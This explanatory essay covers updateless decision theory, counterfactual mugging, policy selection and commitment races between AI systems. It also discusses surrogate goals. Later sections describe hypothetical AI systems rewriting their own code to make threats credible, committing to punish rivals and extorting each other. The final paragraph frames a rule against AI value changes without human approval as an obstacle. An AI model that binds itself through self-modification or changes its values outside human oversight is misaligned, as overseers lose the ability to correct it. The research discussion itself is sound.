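Thinking was risky for the delivery robot because parcels vanished and doors locked while it computed. An agent with unlimited time and unchanging surroundings can also lose by thinking if someone predicts what it will do and rewards it according to the prediction. The predictor violates the last of the conditions under which timing is neutral, which is that nobody predicts the policy or reacts to it.

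### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a game with Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails.

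Seen from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Seen from after the toss, paying loses $100 and brings no benefit at all. Omega doesn't have to be infallible for this conflict to arise. If it predicts correctly with probability r, paying is the better policy whenever 5,000r − 50 is more than 5,000(1 − r), so r only has to be above 0.505.

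In the proof that early and late choice are equivalent, each cell of information contributed one bracket to the sum, and each bracket contained a single action. Here the bracket for heads also contains the action for tails, because that action determines whether Omega pays after heads. An agent that waits, sees tails and maximises only the tails bracket ignores how its action affects the payoff after heads.

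So timing matters to an agent that updates on the coin, even if its computation is unlimited. If it can commit to a policy before the toss, it commits to paying on tails and expects $4,950. If it decides after the toss, it refuses on tails, Omega foresees this, and it gets nothing on heads either. The value of delay is therefore −$4,950. Nesov mentions that the agent could commit by signing a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega, which makes paying Omega $100 cheaper than refusing. But an agent that first hears of the game after the toss can't sign the contract beforehand.

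Updateless choice achieves the same result as the contract without requiring one. The agent follows the policy that looked best before the information arrived, even after it has arrived, and therefore pays. The policy can still include responses to new information, such as taking an umbrella if the sky is grey, but the agent doesn't re-evaluate the policy using its knowledge of how the coin landed.

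### A digit of π instead of a coin

In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

The digit is an 8. An agent that hasn't calculated it has a credence of one half that it is even, so the policy of paying looks worth $4,950. Once the agent has calculated the digit, paying just loses $100, even though the agent has done nothing but think.

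The agent learns the coin's result only when somebody shows it, but it can find out whether the digit is even by reasoning, perhaps as a by-product of some other calculation. Only an agent with limited computation has a reason to fix its policy before it works out the digit. A logically omniscient agent has always given "the digit is even" a probability of 1, so it would never have wanted to commit to paying.

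Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, considers someone who writes a decision-making program today without knowing whether a certain digit is even. That person would want the program to pay Omega later, even if the program had a proof that the digit is even. But once the program has that proof, Omega's request may be like demanding money because 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev saw no obvious solution. If a program is to treat ignorance of arithmetic like any other ignorance and stay consistent over time, it seems to have to choose its policy using a fixed set of initial credences about arithmetic, whatever it later proves.

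### Predicting behaviour under false arithmetic

Using a digit instead of a coin creates a new problem. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done if the digit were even, but no consistent arithmetic allows the digit to be even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) encounters the same problem when it tries to define credences about mathematics for this game.

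Nesov proposes that Omega edit the agent's program. Suppose the agent's rule is "calculate the 10,001st digit and pay if it is odd", and the digit is a 5. Omega finds the place where the program tests whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no" and runs the rest. The edited program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no prize.

This is easy if the test is in one place. A critic in the discussion of the post argues that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if 1 were even, because the result depends on how Omega edits the program. An agent that knew Omega's method could therefore rewrite itself to pass the test. The critic accepts a milder version, in which Omega asks what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, because that only requires running the agent's program on that input. Nesov's post also considers picking the position of the digit at random,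 which makes the game equivalent to one with a coin.

Participants in the discussion of Slepnev's post suggested another criterion, based on proof length. Omega would compare the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and accept the statement with the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, both statements are true in the logician's sense because their "if" part is false, but one may follow in a few lines from the agent's program while the other requires calculating the digit of π. The criterion gives strange results if the digit itself has a very short proof, because the agent could then fail the test for reasons unrelated to its policy.

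An agent's payoff can depend on the details of Omega's program as well as on the agent's own decisions. Suppose an agent calculates the digit before choosing its policy. If the digit is odd, it adopts the policy of paying should the digit ever appear to be even, which costs it nothing. If the digit is even, it refuses to pay. If Omega alters only what the agent sees when the request arrives, and not the earlier calculation, this agent gets $10,000 for every odd digit and never pays. It averages $5,000, which is $50 more than an agent that always pays. If Omega also alters the calculation, it predicts that the agent will refuse, and the agent gets nothing.

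Making Omega ignorant too removes the impossible arithmetic. Suppose neither Omega nor the agent can calculate the digit before next week. Today, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay if the digit is even, and locks $10,000 × p in a box that the agent may open if the digit is odd. The expected value for an agent that is certain to pay is again $4,950. Omega only makes a forecast, which the agent can influence only through what it is already disposed to do today. Early and late choice therefore still conflict, even though nobody has to reason about false arithmetic.

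### Agent Simulates Predictor

A related problem starts from Newcomb's problem, which *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) summarises. An agent may take only box B or both boxes A and B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise.

In the variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, which *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* attributes to Gary Drescher, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent can simulate the predictor completely and find out what is in box B.

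If the agent does this first, it then treats the content of box B as a fact that its choice can't affect. If the box is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. A predictor that understands such agents leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent chooses a policy before it runs the simulation. It doesn't yet know the prediction, but it knows that the predictor can follow the agent's short reasoning about which policy to choose. The policy "take only box B, whatever the simulation shows" therefore leads to a full box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it had computed the prediction first, it would have got $999,000 less. An agent with unlimited computation can't choose this early unless it can set aside what it knows, because it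 has always known the prediction.

An answer in the discussion *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes the early agent's reasoning. The agent can decide that if it later finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it will take only one and so make the proof's conclusion false. This policy makes the predictor less likely to expect it to take both boxes. An agent that has already found the proof sees no point in the policy, because it considers the prediction settled.

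In Slepnev's formal model, the agent has more computing power, while the predictor has stronger axioms, which can prove that the agent's axioms never lead to false conclusions. The agent can then simulate the predictor while the predictor proves theorems about the agent. An agent that relies on proofs has trouble finding the right moment to commit. As the discussion of *Predictable Exploration* (2017) explains, it would have to establish at a single stage both that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do and that it is late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. There is probably no such stage. An agent with probabilistic beliefs is better placed because it can come to trust a predictor whose axioms it can't verify.

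### Policy selection

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski sketched a method for choosing policies early, and Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, works it out further. It uses a logical inductor, the market of prices for mathematical claims from the discussion of the prime bet, and stops it at two different stages. For the nth decision problem:

1. The agent runs the inductor to an early stage f(n), which is much smaller than n.
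2. It uses the credences of that stage to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and picks the best. A policy is a program that takes the later state of the inductor as its input and outputs an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
4. It feeds the result into the chosen policy and does what the policy outputs.

If π stands for a policy, P_n for the credences at stage n and E_f(n) for an expectation at the early stage, the method is

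choose π to maximise E_f(n)[ U | the agent adopts π ], then do π(P_n)

For example, if f(n) were the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent would choose its policy for problem 1,048,576 at stage 20. The policy can be very simple, because the agent can leave most of the computation to stage n. One candidate policy is "take the action with the highest expected utility at stage n", so the agent can still choose to act as an updating agent would.

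The agent occasionally adopts a policy at random to learn what each one leads to. Otherwise, it might wrongly believe that an option worth 10 is worth −10, so never take it and never find out. In problems like Newcomb's, the payoff depends on what others can predict, but random experiments usually show what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski's agent draws its random choices so that the inductor can't predict them at stage f(n) but anyone who computes for longer can. The agent therefore sees how a predictor treats each policy when the predictor knows the agent has adopted it.

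The list of policies has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grew too fast, the agent would often pick a policy only because the early credences overrated it, since the highest of many rough estimates is often an overestimate.

The early stage, f(n), must be late enough for the inductor to have sensible beliefs about the situation, but early enough that it hasn't yet learned the fact that would spoil the choice. Suppose the inductor has sensible beliefs about Omega by stage 50 and works out the digit of π at stage 200. The agent will then pay if f(n) is anywhere from 50 to 199. But if the digit is easy enough for the inductor to work out at stage 30, no choice of f(n) meets both requirements. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay on easier digits, but its policies take longer to become reasonable. Demski acknowledges the trade-off, says that the method offers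 no principled way to choose f, and calls it "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The results also cover only what the agent converges to over an endless series of problems.

Demski nevertheless claims that the trick handles many cases. In counterfactual mugging with a digit, the agent comes to pay as long as the digit is too hard for stage f(n) to compute. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it comes to take only box B, as long as the predictor can reproduce the choice of policy. The best policy depends on how the predictor fills box B. If the predictor fills B whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only B, the agent can take both boxes in just under 5% of cases, which raises its average payoff by up to $50. If it puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the agent should always take only B.

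In another case, a creator wants an agent that plants flowers. The creator examines the agent's program carefully and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but less bad than never having existed. Once the agent knows that it exists, it seems to have no reason to plant, but if it chooses a policy before it knows this, it will choose to plant. If the agent's initial information already includes axioms about itself or data from its senses, no stage is early enough for it to choose that policy.

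In another case, known as XOR blackmail, a predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent's property. The predictor sends a letter demanding money if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that holds the letter may reason that people who get it and pay have had no disaster, while people who get it and refuse have had one, and conclude that it had better pay. Judged from before the letter arrives, this is plainly a mistake. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1% and the letter demands $1,000. An agent that pays gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. An agent that refuses gets it only when the disaster has struck, and pays nothing. The disaster is equally likely in both cases, so policy selection leads to refusing.

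The claim is weakest for the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Demski thinks it plausible that agents would settle on cooperating with a slightly higher probability than they expect of the other player. This rewards the other player for cooperating. But Demski points out that it isn't an equilibrium, because the best reply to such a player is to cooperate slightly less.

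### Troll Bridge

Demski also describes a case that policy selection fails to solve. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. If the agent crosses during one of its random experiments, the troll blows up the bridge. If it crosses at any other time, it gets over safely. Even an agent that starts out believing this will, according to Demski's sketch of a proof, eventually stop crossing:

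1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing ends badly.
2. The agent's credences will then reflect the proof, so it will cross only as an experiment.
3. The troll blows up the bridge during experiments, so crossing does end badly.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if there is a proof that crossing ends badly, then crossing ends badly.
5. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system of ordinary arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. So the agent can prove that crossing ends badly.

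From then on, the agent crosses only in experiments. The bridge blows up each time, which seems to confirm its fears.

Choosing the policy earlier only postpones this. The proof has a fixed length and f(n) grows without limit, so the early stage will eventually contain the proof too. If f(n) stopped growing, the agent would never find the proof, but its early beliefs would never improve either. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. One participant in the discussion doubted it and suggested considering an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the initial money bets heavily that crossing is safe. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money as soon as the inductor found the proof, at least in versions of logical induction where a proved claim immediately gets a price of one dollar. Demski agreed that the point needed checking.

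### Choosing a policy early and thinking late

*Looking for Recommendations* distinguishes when the agent chooses its policy from when it stops thinking and acts. It recommends that the agent choose its policy as early as it sensibly can, then keep thinking for as long as it can before acting.

Suppose the agent will play Omega's game with a digit of π and will also take a quiz that pays $1,000 for correctly saying whether the same digit is even. A guess is right half the time.

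| Strategy | Omega's game | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calculate the digit | 4,950 | 500 | 5,450 |
| Calculate it, then do what looks best each time | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Choose the policy first: calculate the digit, use it in the quiz, and pay Omega if asked | 4,950 | 1,000 | 5,950 |

The amounts are expected dollars before the agent does the calculation. Refusing to calculate protects the agent in Omega's game but loses the benefit of calculating in the quiz. The third strategy gets the full benefit in both cases. It is a complete policy like Savage's, but it depends on the result of a calculation instead of the state of the sixth egg. An agent that decides beforehand how to use information can't be hurt by learning it.

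But the agent has to know about both games when it chooses the policy. If it hasn't heard of the quiz, it can't plan for it specifically and has to rely on general rules about when to use what it works out later. It also remains bound by its choice. Demski notes that the early policy may include looking for better policies and imitating them, but the method doesn't guarantee this. An agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow while staying consistent with its earlier self would be more satisfactory, but Demski doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

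### No perfect moment to fix the policy

An agent doesn't need accurate beliefs at an early stage if it can recognise how inaccurate they are and leave the question to a later stage. Suppose some of those who claim to be Omega are swindlers who ask for $100 and never pay anyone. If a share q of them are honest, the policy of paying is worth 4,950q − 100(1 − q) dollars per encounter, which is positive if q is above about 2%. An agent that puts q at one half, and knows that this is a wild guess, will choose the policy "find out how common swindlers are, then pay if more than 2% are honest". If it mistakes the guess for knowledge, it will simply choose to pay, and will lose about $95 per encounter on average if only one in a thousand is honest. Logical induction does little to prevent this mistake, because its guarantees hold only in the long run.

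The agent could add another stage, using stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use stage f(n), which decides how to use stage n. According to a reply in the discussion of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, this gives more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but also gives control to a stage at which the agent knows even less. The reply also argues that the problem has no general solution. What Demski calls "the chaos of a too-early market state" just means that the agent has not yet learnt enough, but if it knows what it should have set aside, it has already learnt too much. To separate the facts it should learn before choosing a policy from those it should set aside, the agent would have to think about both.

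The agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, an agent that knows the digit is even will see no reason to ignore it. If the decision doesn't depend on them, the agent has in effect fixed its policy early, with all the errors of its early beliefs. An agent that updates on some facts and not on others has both problems to some degree. The argument rules out a rule that works whatever the agent's initial beliefs are, but not one that works well in the circumstances the agent actually meets.

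A simple compromise is for the agent to update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent pays when Omega uses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit the agent has calculated. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it loses only in games about mathematics, which may be rare. But it is hard to say why the two cases differ. A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. The agent is then ignorant of an ordinary fact about the world, yet can learn it by calculating.

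Another way to decide when to choose a policy is to check which facts the predictor holds fixed. Suppose Omega uses a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On a 1, it pays $200 to agents that would pay $100 on a 0. The agent can look at a hint that matches the bit three times in four. Always paying earns $50 on average. An agent that pays only when the hint is 1 averages 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = $125 in those cases and $0 in the others, or $62.50 overall. This works if Omega leaves the hint unchanged when it considers what the agent would do on a 0. If Omega changes the hint to 0 as well, it always concludes that the agent would refuse. The agent then never gets the $200 but still pays when the hint is 1 and the bit is 0, so it loses $12.50 on average. The agent should therefore learn every fact that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical case and choose its policy before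 learning those that change, which requires knowing how the predictor works.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers a version of the problem in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. The amounts are the same each week, so an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which makes updateless choice the general rule, pays forever. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

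The doubt goes beyond people's feelings about money, because an agent with a wide range of initial beliefs may never act on what it learns. Demski imagines an agent that initially gives a 50% probability to ending up in a world of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, this agent will refuse Omega on Earth for the sake of the lizards, however certain it becomes that they don't exist. Textbook applications of UDT avoid this by assuming that the agent's initial beliefs match the stated problem, which means it has somehow already learnt which problem it faces.

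Demski considers requiring an agent to take every fact into account eventually, though perhaps after a long lag. For example, an agent might act in week t on what it knew in week t/2. If it learns in week 100 how the coin landed, it pays until week 200 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, it keeps paying, because the latest result is always too recent for it to act on. Demski doesn't fully endorse the requirement, and has an imaginary opponent object that such an agent would want to rewrite itself so as never to update. Demski replies that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would keep its own rule either, and that one with poor initial beliefs probably wouldn't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketches basic results on when agents that follow various forms of UDT keep their properties over time.

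Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, recalls in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that when the theory was new, it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and several other problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the remaining problems would stay open.

### Refusing to pay

Some people reject the premise and would keep the $100. The coin has landed, Omega won't come back, and it would have paid the $10,000 only in a course of events that didn't happen. A person who cares only about what can still happen can refuse without contradicting herself. One participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post finds refusal especially natural when a digit replaces the coin toss. An agent learns from a coin toss which of several possible worlds it is in, but it can learn from a calculation that one of the worlds it had been planning for was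 never possible.

Another objection accepts the reasoning about policies but questions which payoffs it counts. A participant in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* invents No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Omega's game, paying is the better policy only if 4,950(1 − p) is more than 10,000p, or p is below about one third. This doesn't refute updateless choice, since an updateless agent would take No-mega into account, but it shows that the answer depends on the agent's beliefs, before it meets any predictor, about which ones it will meet. Few people have considered those beliefs.

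Defenders of paying Omega try to make it seem less strange with examples like this one. A neighbour buys a woman a $100 lottery ticket while she is out. Only two tickets are left and one of them wins $10,000, so the ticket has an expected value of $5,000, but it loses. Most people in her position would probably pay the neighbour back. But they would also have to go on living next to him, which is a reason to pay that they don't have with Omega.

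A symmetrical version of the game is harder to dismiss. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays always ends up with $9,900, while one that looks at the coin first, reasons that its $100 can't affect the prize, and refuses always ends up with nothing. The policy of paying is therefore better however the coin lands, not just on average. In the original game, an agent that pays on tails is $100 poorer than one that refuses, so someone can pay in the symmetrical version and refuse in the original without contradiction.

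Someone who would refuse on tails still has good reason to sign Nesov's contract before the toss, if she hears about the game in time. If the game uses a digit of π instead of a coin, she has to sign before she has computed the digit, and if the digit is easy to compute, she may have very little time to consider the contract.

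## Two rivals in a game of Chicken: the pressure to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses, but both would rather swerve than crash. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid the crash. Omega followed fixed rules that the agent could only adapt to, whereas each driver in Chicken chooses their own rule and adapts to what they learn about the other's.

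### When learning does harm

A driver who sees the rival throw the steering wheel out of the oncoming car should swerve. The rival throws it out only because the driver can see it. If the rival knew the driver was blindfolded, throwing out the wheel couldn't influence the driver and would only remove the rival's own chance of avoiding a crash. Being able to see can therefore make a driver worse off, because the guarantee that free information never hurts doesn't extend to games.

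Working out what a rival will do can harm an agent in the same way as seeing the rival do it. Suppose an agent studies a future negotiating partner and concludes that the partner will never accept less than 80% of what they have to share. If the agent cares only about what it can still get, it will settle for 20%. A partner that foresees this has a good reason to become that stubborn, which it would not have had if the agent had never done the analysis.

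### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when both sides understand this. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in themselves to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later. Each therefore wants to commit before learning of the other's commitment, possibly before thinking properly about what to commit to.

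Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or let it grow. Both gain if they leave the pot alone for a long time, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, both agents would gain from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

The results can be disastrous even if each side demands only what it considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of energy, and the first can use all of it but the second at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the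 same fraction of the most it could gain, or about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first system insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second on Nash, they go to war.

Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and isn't certain the problem is big. He wrote about it because people may soon build AI systems that can bind themselves by changing their own code, which is far easier than anything a person can do to make a threat credible.

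### What "first" means

"First" and "later" here describe which agent adapts to the other's commitment, not clock time. Suppose one agent will lock in a demand on Friday. On Monday, its rival works out what the demand will be and decides to accept it. The rival decides four days earlier but still comes second, because it adapts to the other agent's commitment. Kokotajlo pictures each agent as having its own timeline, along which it learns about others and makes choices. At any point on that timeline, the agent gives way to the commitments it has learnt about so far.

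A better reasoner can therefore lose the race to commit first by working out too much too soon, as the powerful agent in Agent Simulates Predictor did. Adopting updateless choice means making many commitments at once, so an agent that plans to adopt it has to decide how much game theory to think through first.

### A worked example

Suppose each of two agents can commit now or think first. An agent that thinks first finds out whether its rival has committed and, if so, gives way. Each cell shows the agent's payoff, then its rival's.

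| | Rival commits now | Rival thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits now | −10, −10 | 5, 1 |
| Agent thinks first | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the rival is sure to think, the agent should commit and get 5 instead of 3. If the rival is sure to commit, the agent should think and get 1 instead of −10. So there are two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other thinks, but identical agents have no way to tell which of them should do which. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the rival commits with probability q, the agent expects

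commit: −10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 15q

think: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

These are equal at q = 2/13, or about 15%. If both agents commit with this probability, they collide about 2.4% of the time (4/169), and each expects a payoff of about 2.69. Each would get 3 if they could rely on each other to think. When exactly one commits, their payoffs total 6, the same as when both think, so the expected loss of 0.31 each comes entirely from collisions.

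In this equilibrium the value of delay is zero, because committing and thinking are both worth 2.69. Delay has positive value if the probability that the rival commits is above 2/13, and negative value if it is below, so the agent's choice depends on its estimate of that probability. If each agent believes that the other commits only 10% of the time, each expects 3.5 from committing and 2.8 from thinking. Both therefore commit, and both get −10. Agents that commit before studying each other have to rely on such estimates.

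Well-informed agents are more careful when a collision would be worse. If a collision is worth −100 to each, they each commit with probability 2/103, collide about once in 2,650 games, and expect a payoff of 2.96. But a worse collision doesn't make agents more careful if they commit before working out how bad it would be.

### What the example leaves out

The table assigns a fixed value of 5 to a successful early commitment, although hasty commitments are often bad. If haste reduces the winner's payoff to 4, each agent commits with probability 1/12. If it reduces the payoff below 3, committing early is never worthwhile, so there is no race. A race therefore occurs only if hasty commitments still benefit whoever makes them. Agents may also misjudge whether a commitment will benefit them. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave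 her candy, and asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible.

The table also assumes that an agent that thinks first always notices a commitment and believes it. DiGiovanni's 2026 research plan, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose each commits at a random moment in the same hour, unless it has already verified a commitment by the other. They lock in incompatible demands about 16% of the time if verification takes five minutes, and about 3% of the time if it takes one minute.

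Finally, the agents play only once. If others are watching, an agent may refuse to give way in order to discourage later rivals from committing. Colliding with a committed rival leaves it 11 worse off than giving way. If its reputation persuades each later rival to think instead of committing, the agent gains 2 each time, so it needs at least six later encounters to come out ahead. But reputation doesn't always discourage agents from committing first. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem, which states that repeated games can have a very wide range of equilibria, and argues that whoever commits first can still dominate in some of them.

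### Would capable agents see the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to bind themselves may not yet be clever enough to foresee all this and think first, because the race rewards them for committing while they are still immature. The worked example supports him in a different way, since the agents in the symmetric equilibrium understand the game perfectly and still collide once in 42 games.

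The agents need a way to coordinate, such as a coin toss they can both see. They can agree that one commits on heads and the other on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 3, and they never collide. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because the agent that has to think gets 1 and would get −10 if it committed instead. But they have to agree on the coin before either commits, and in the cases that worry Kokotajlo they haven't met.

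Two similar agents might both avoid committing early without any contact. If an agent's rival reasons exactly as it does, they will either both commit or both think, so the agent may treat its choice as one between −10 for committing and 3 for thinking. If the rival instead copies the agent's choice with probability r and otherwise thinks, committing is worth 5 − 15r and thinking is worth 3. Thinking is then better if r is above 2/15, so even a modest similarity is enough. This argument works only for agents that count such a correlation as a reason to act, and it doesn't help agents whose designs differ from their rivals'.

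A post from April 2025 went further and argued that superintelligent systems could easily solve the problem. According to the post, there is hardly any time pressure, because an agent can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't examine its rival before committing. It should then commit to demanding roughly half of what is at stake, with mild penalties if the demands overlap. In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%.

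This works well for small disagreements. But if two agents each demand d%, the same rule gives each of them (200 − 3d)%. The two AI systems that demand 60% would therefore get 20% each, and if both demanded two thirds, they would get nothing.

The author soon doubted whether an agent could think clearly about its commitment without imagining its rival accurately enough to learn what the rival threatens. Four days after publishing, the author also described a possibly fatal flaw. It seems sensible for an agent to make an exception for rivals that committed before they could have known about the exception. Giving way to these rivals avoids a pointless fight and can't tempt anyone who takes the exception into account. But then agents that commit without thinking win after all. The author still thinks graded penalties would stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

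### Refusing to reward early commitments

An agent can also remove the incentive to commit first by sometimes refusing to give way. In the worked example, a rival that commits gets 5 if the agent gives way and −10 if it doesn't, compared with 3 if both think. The agent needs to refuse only slightly more than 2 times in 15 to make committing worse for the rival than thinking. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post described the same policy for dividing $10. If the fair share is $5 and the other side demands $6, the participant would accept with a probability just under 5/6, so that the other side gets slightly less than $5 on average, however early it commits.

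This policy deters rivals that take it into account before they commit, but not those that have already committed or don't care. The agent gets 3 against a rival that is deterred and averages about −0.47 against one that isn't, whereas always giving way would get it 1 against either. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if it deters more than about 42% of the rivals that would otherwise commit.

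The philosopher Derek Parfit told a story in 1984 that shows the remaining risk. Two people live on an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats and making this obvious. One day the other man forgets this, repeats his threat to get a coconut, and carries it out when the former slave ignores him. Parfit considers it rational to become a person who ignores threats, but not to ignore this one.

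Other participants in the discussion objected that a rival can use the same strategy in reverse. It can commit to punishing anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own, which pressures the agent to change its standard. Each side then relies on the other to adapt, and refusal doesn't settle which of them should. Refusal therefore works best when both sides already agree on what is fair.

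### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol, a proposed set of rules for making commitments through a shared system such as a blockchain, gives agents a fixed period to withdraw a commitment before it becomes binding. During that period, each agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, in a coded form that nobody can read until the period ends. An agent's decision may depend on the decision about an earlier commitment, but not on the decision about a later one.

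Suppose Alice commits to driving straight one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, does the same a second later. If they have a one-minute period in which to withdraw, both have time to see the problem. Bob can decide to withdraw if Alice doesn't, but Alice can't make her decision depend on his, so she keeps her commitment and he swerves. A further rule lets them bargain. In the proposal's example, swerving is worth −20 to Bob and winning is worth 10 to Alice. Bob could offer a deal in which they both stop, he publicly declares her the braver driver, and he pays her 1. Alice would then get 11 and Bob −1.

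In the worked example, the protocol would turn a collision into payoffs of 5 and 1. Since committing would no longer be dangerous, both agents would commit immediately. If they were equally fast, each would get 3 on average, and the loss from racing would disappear. If one were always faster, it would get 5 every time.

The protocol's weak point is enforcement. An agent that wants to commit immediately can do so outside the system, or give its decision to a trusted third party that vouches for it. The second agent may also drive straight on to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. And the protocol ranks commitments by when agents publish them, so it can't help an agent that predicted its rival's commitment and adapted to it before either agent published.

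### Making conflict less harmful

Agents that can't avoid incompatible commitments may still be able to make the consequences less severe. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni gives two main examples in his agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. In the first, agents bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting. In the second, an agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, such as preventing anyone from painting a certain rock blue. An extorter can then threaten to paint the rock. The successor gives in as often as it would to a threat of real harm, but if it refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, nobody suffers. Caspar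 Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

The agents don't need to agree on a fair division, which the two systems with different bargaining standards failed to do, but they have to keep their demands unchanged. Suppose a simulated conflict raises the payoff from a collision in the worked example from −10 to −2. If each agent still commits with probability 2/13, each now expects 2.88 instead of 2.69. But committing is now less dangerous, so in the new symmetric equilibrium each agent commits with probability 2/5. They collide 16% of the time, and each expects only 2.2, which is less than the original 2.69.

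DiGiovanni therefore asks what an agent must show before others will take part. One possible condition is that its demands are the same as they would be if the other side had not taken part. A stricter condition is that its demands are the same as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent might demand 60% whether or not this rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't counted on a simulated war. That agent meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary.

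Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal when it decides what to demand really minds threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. It may also be harder to persuade a rival to accept a safe Pareto improvement once one side has moved. Both points favour deciding early how to limit the damage from conflict and leaving the demands until later. A hasty rule can make this impossible. For example, if developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal when nobody is left to ask.

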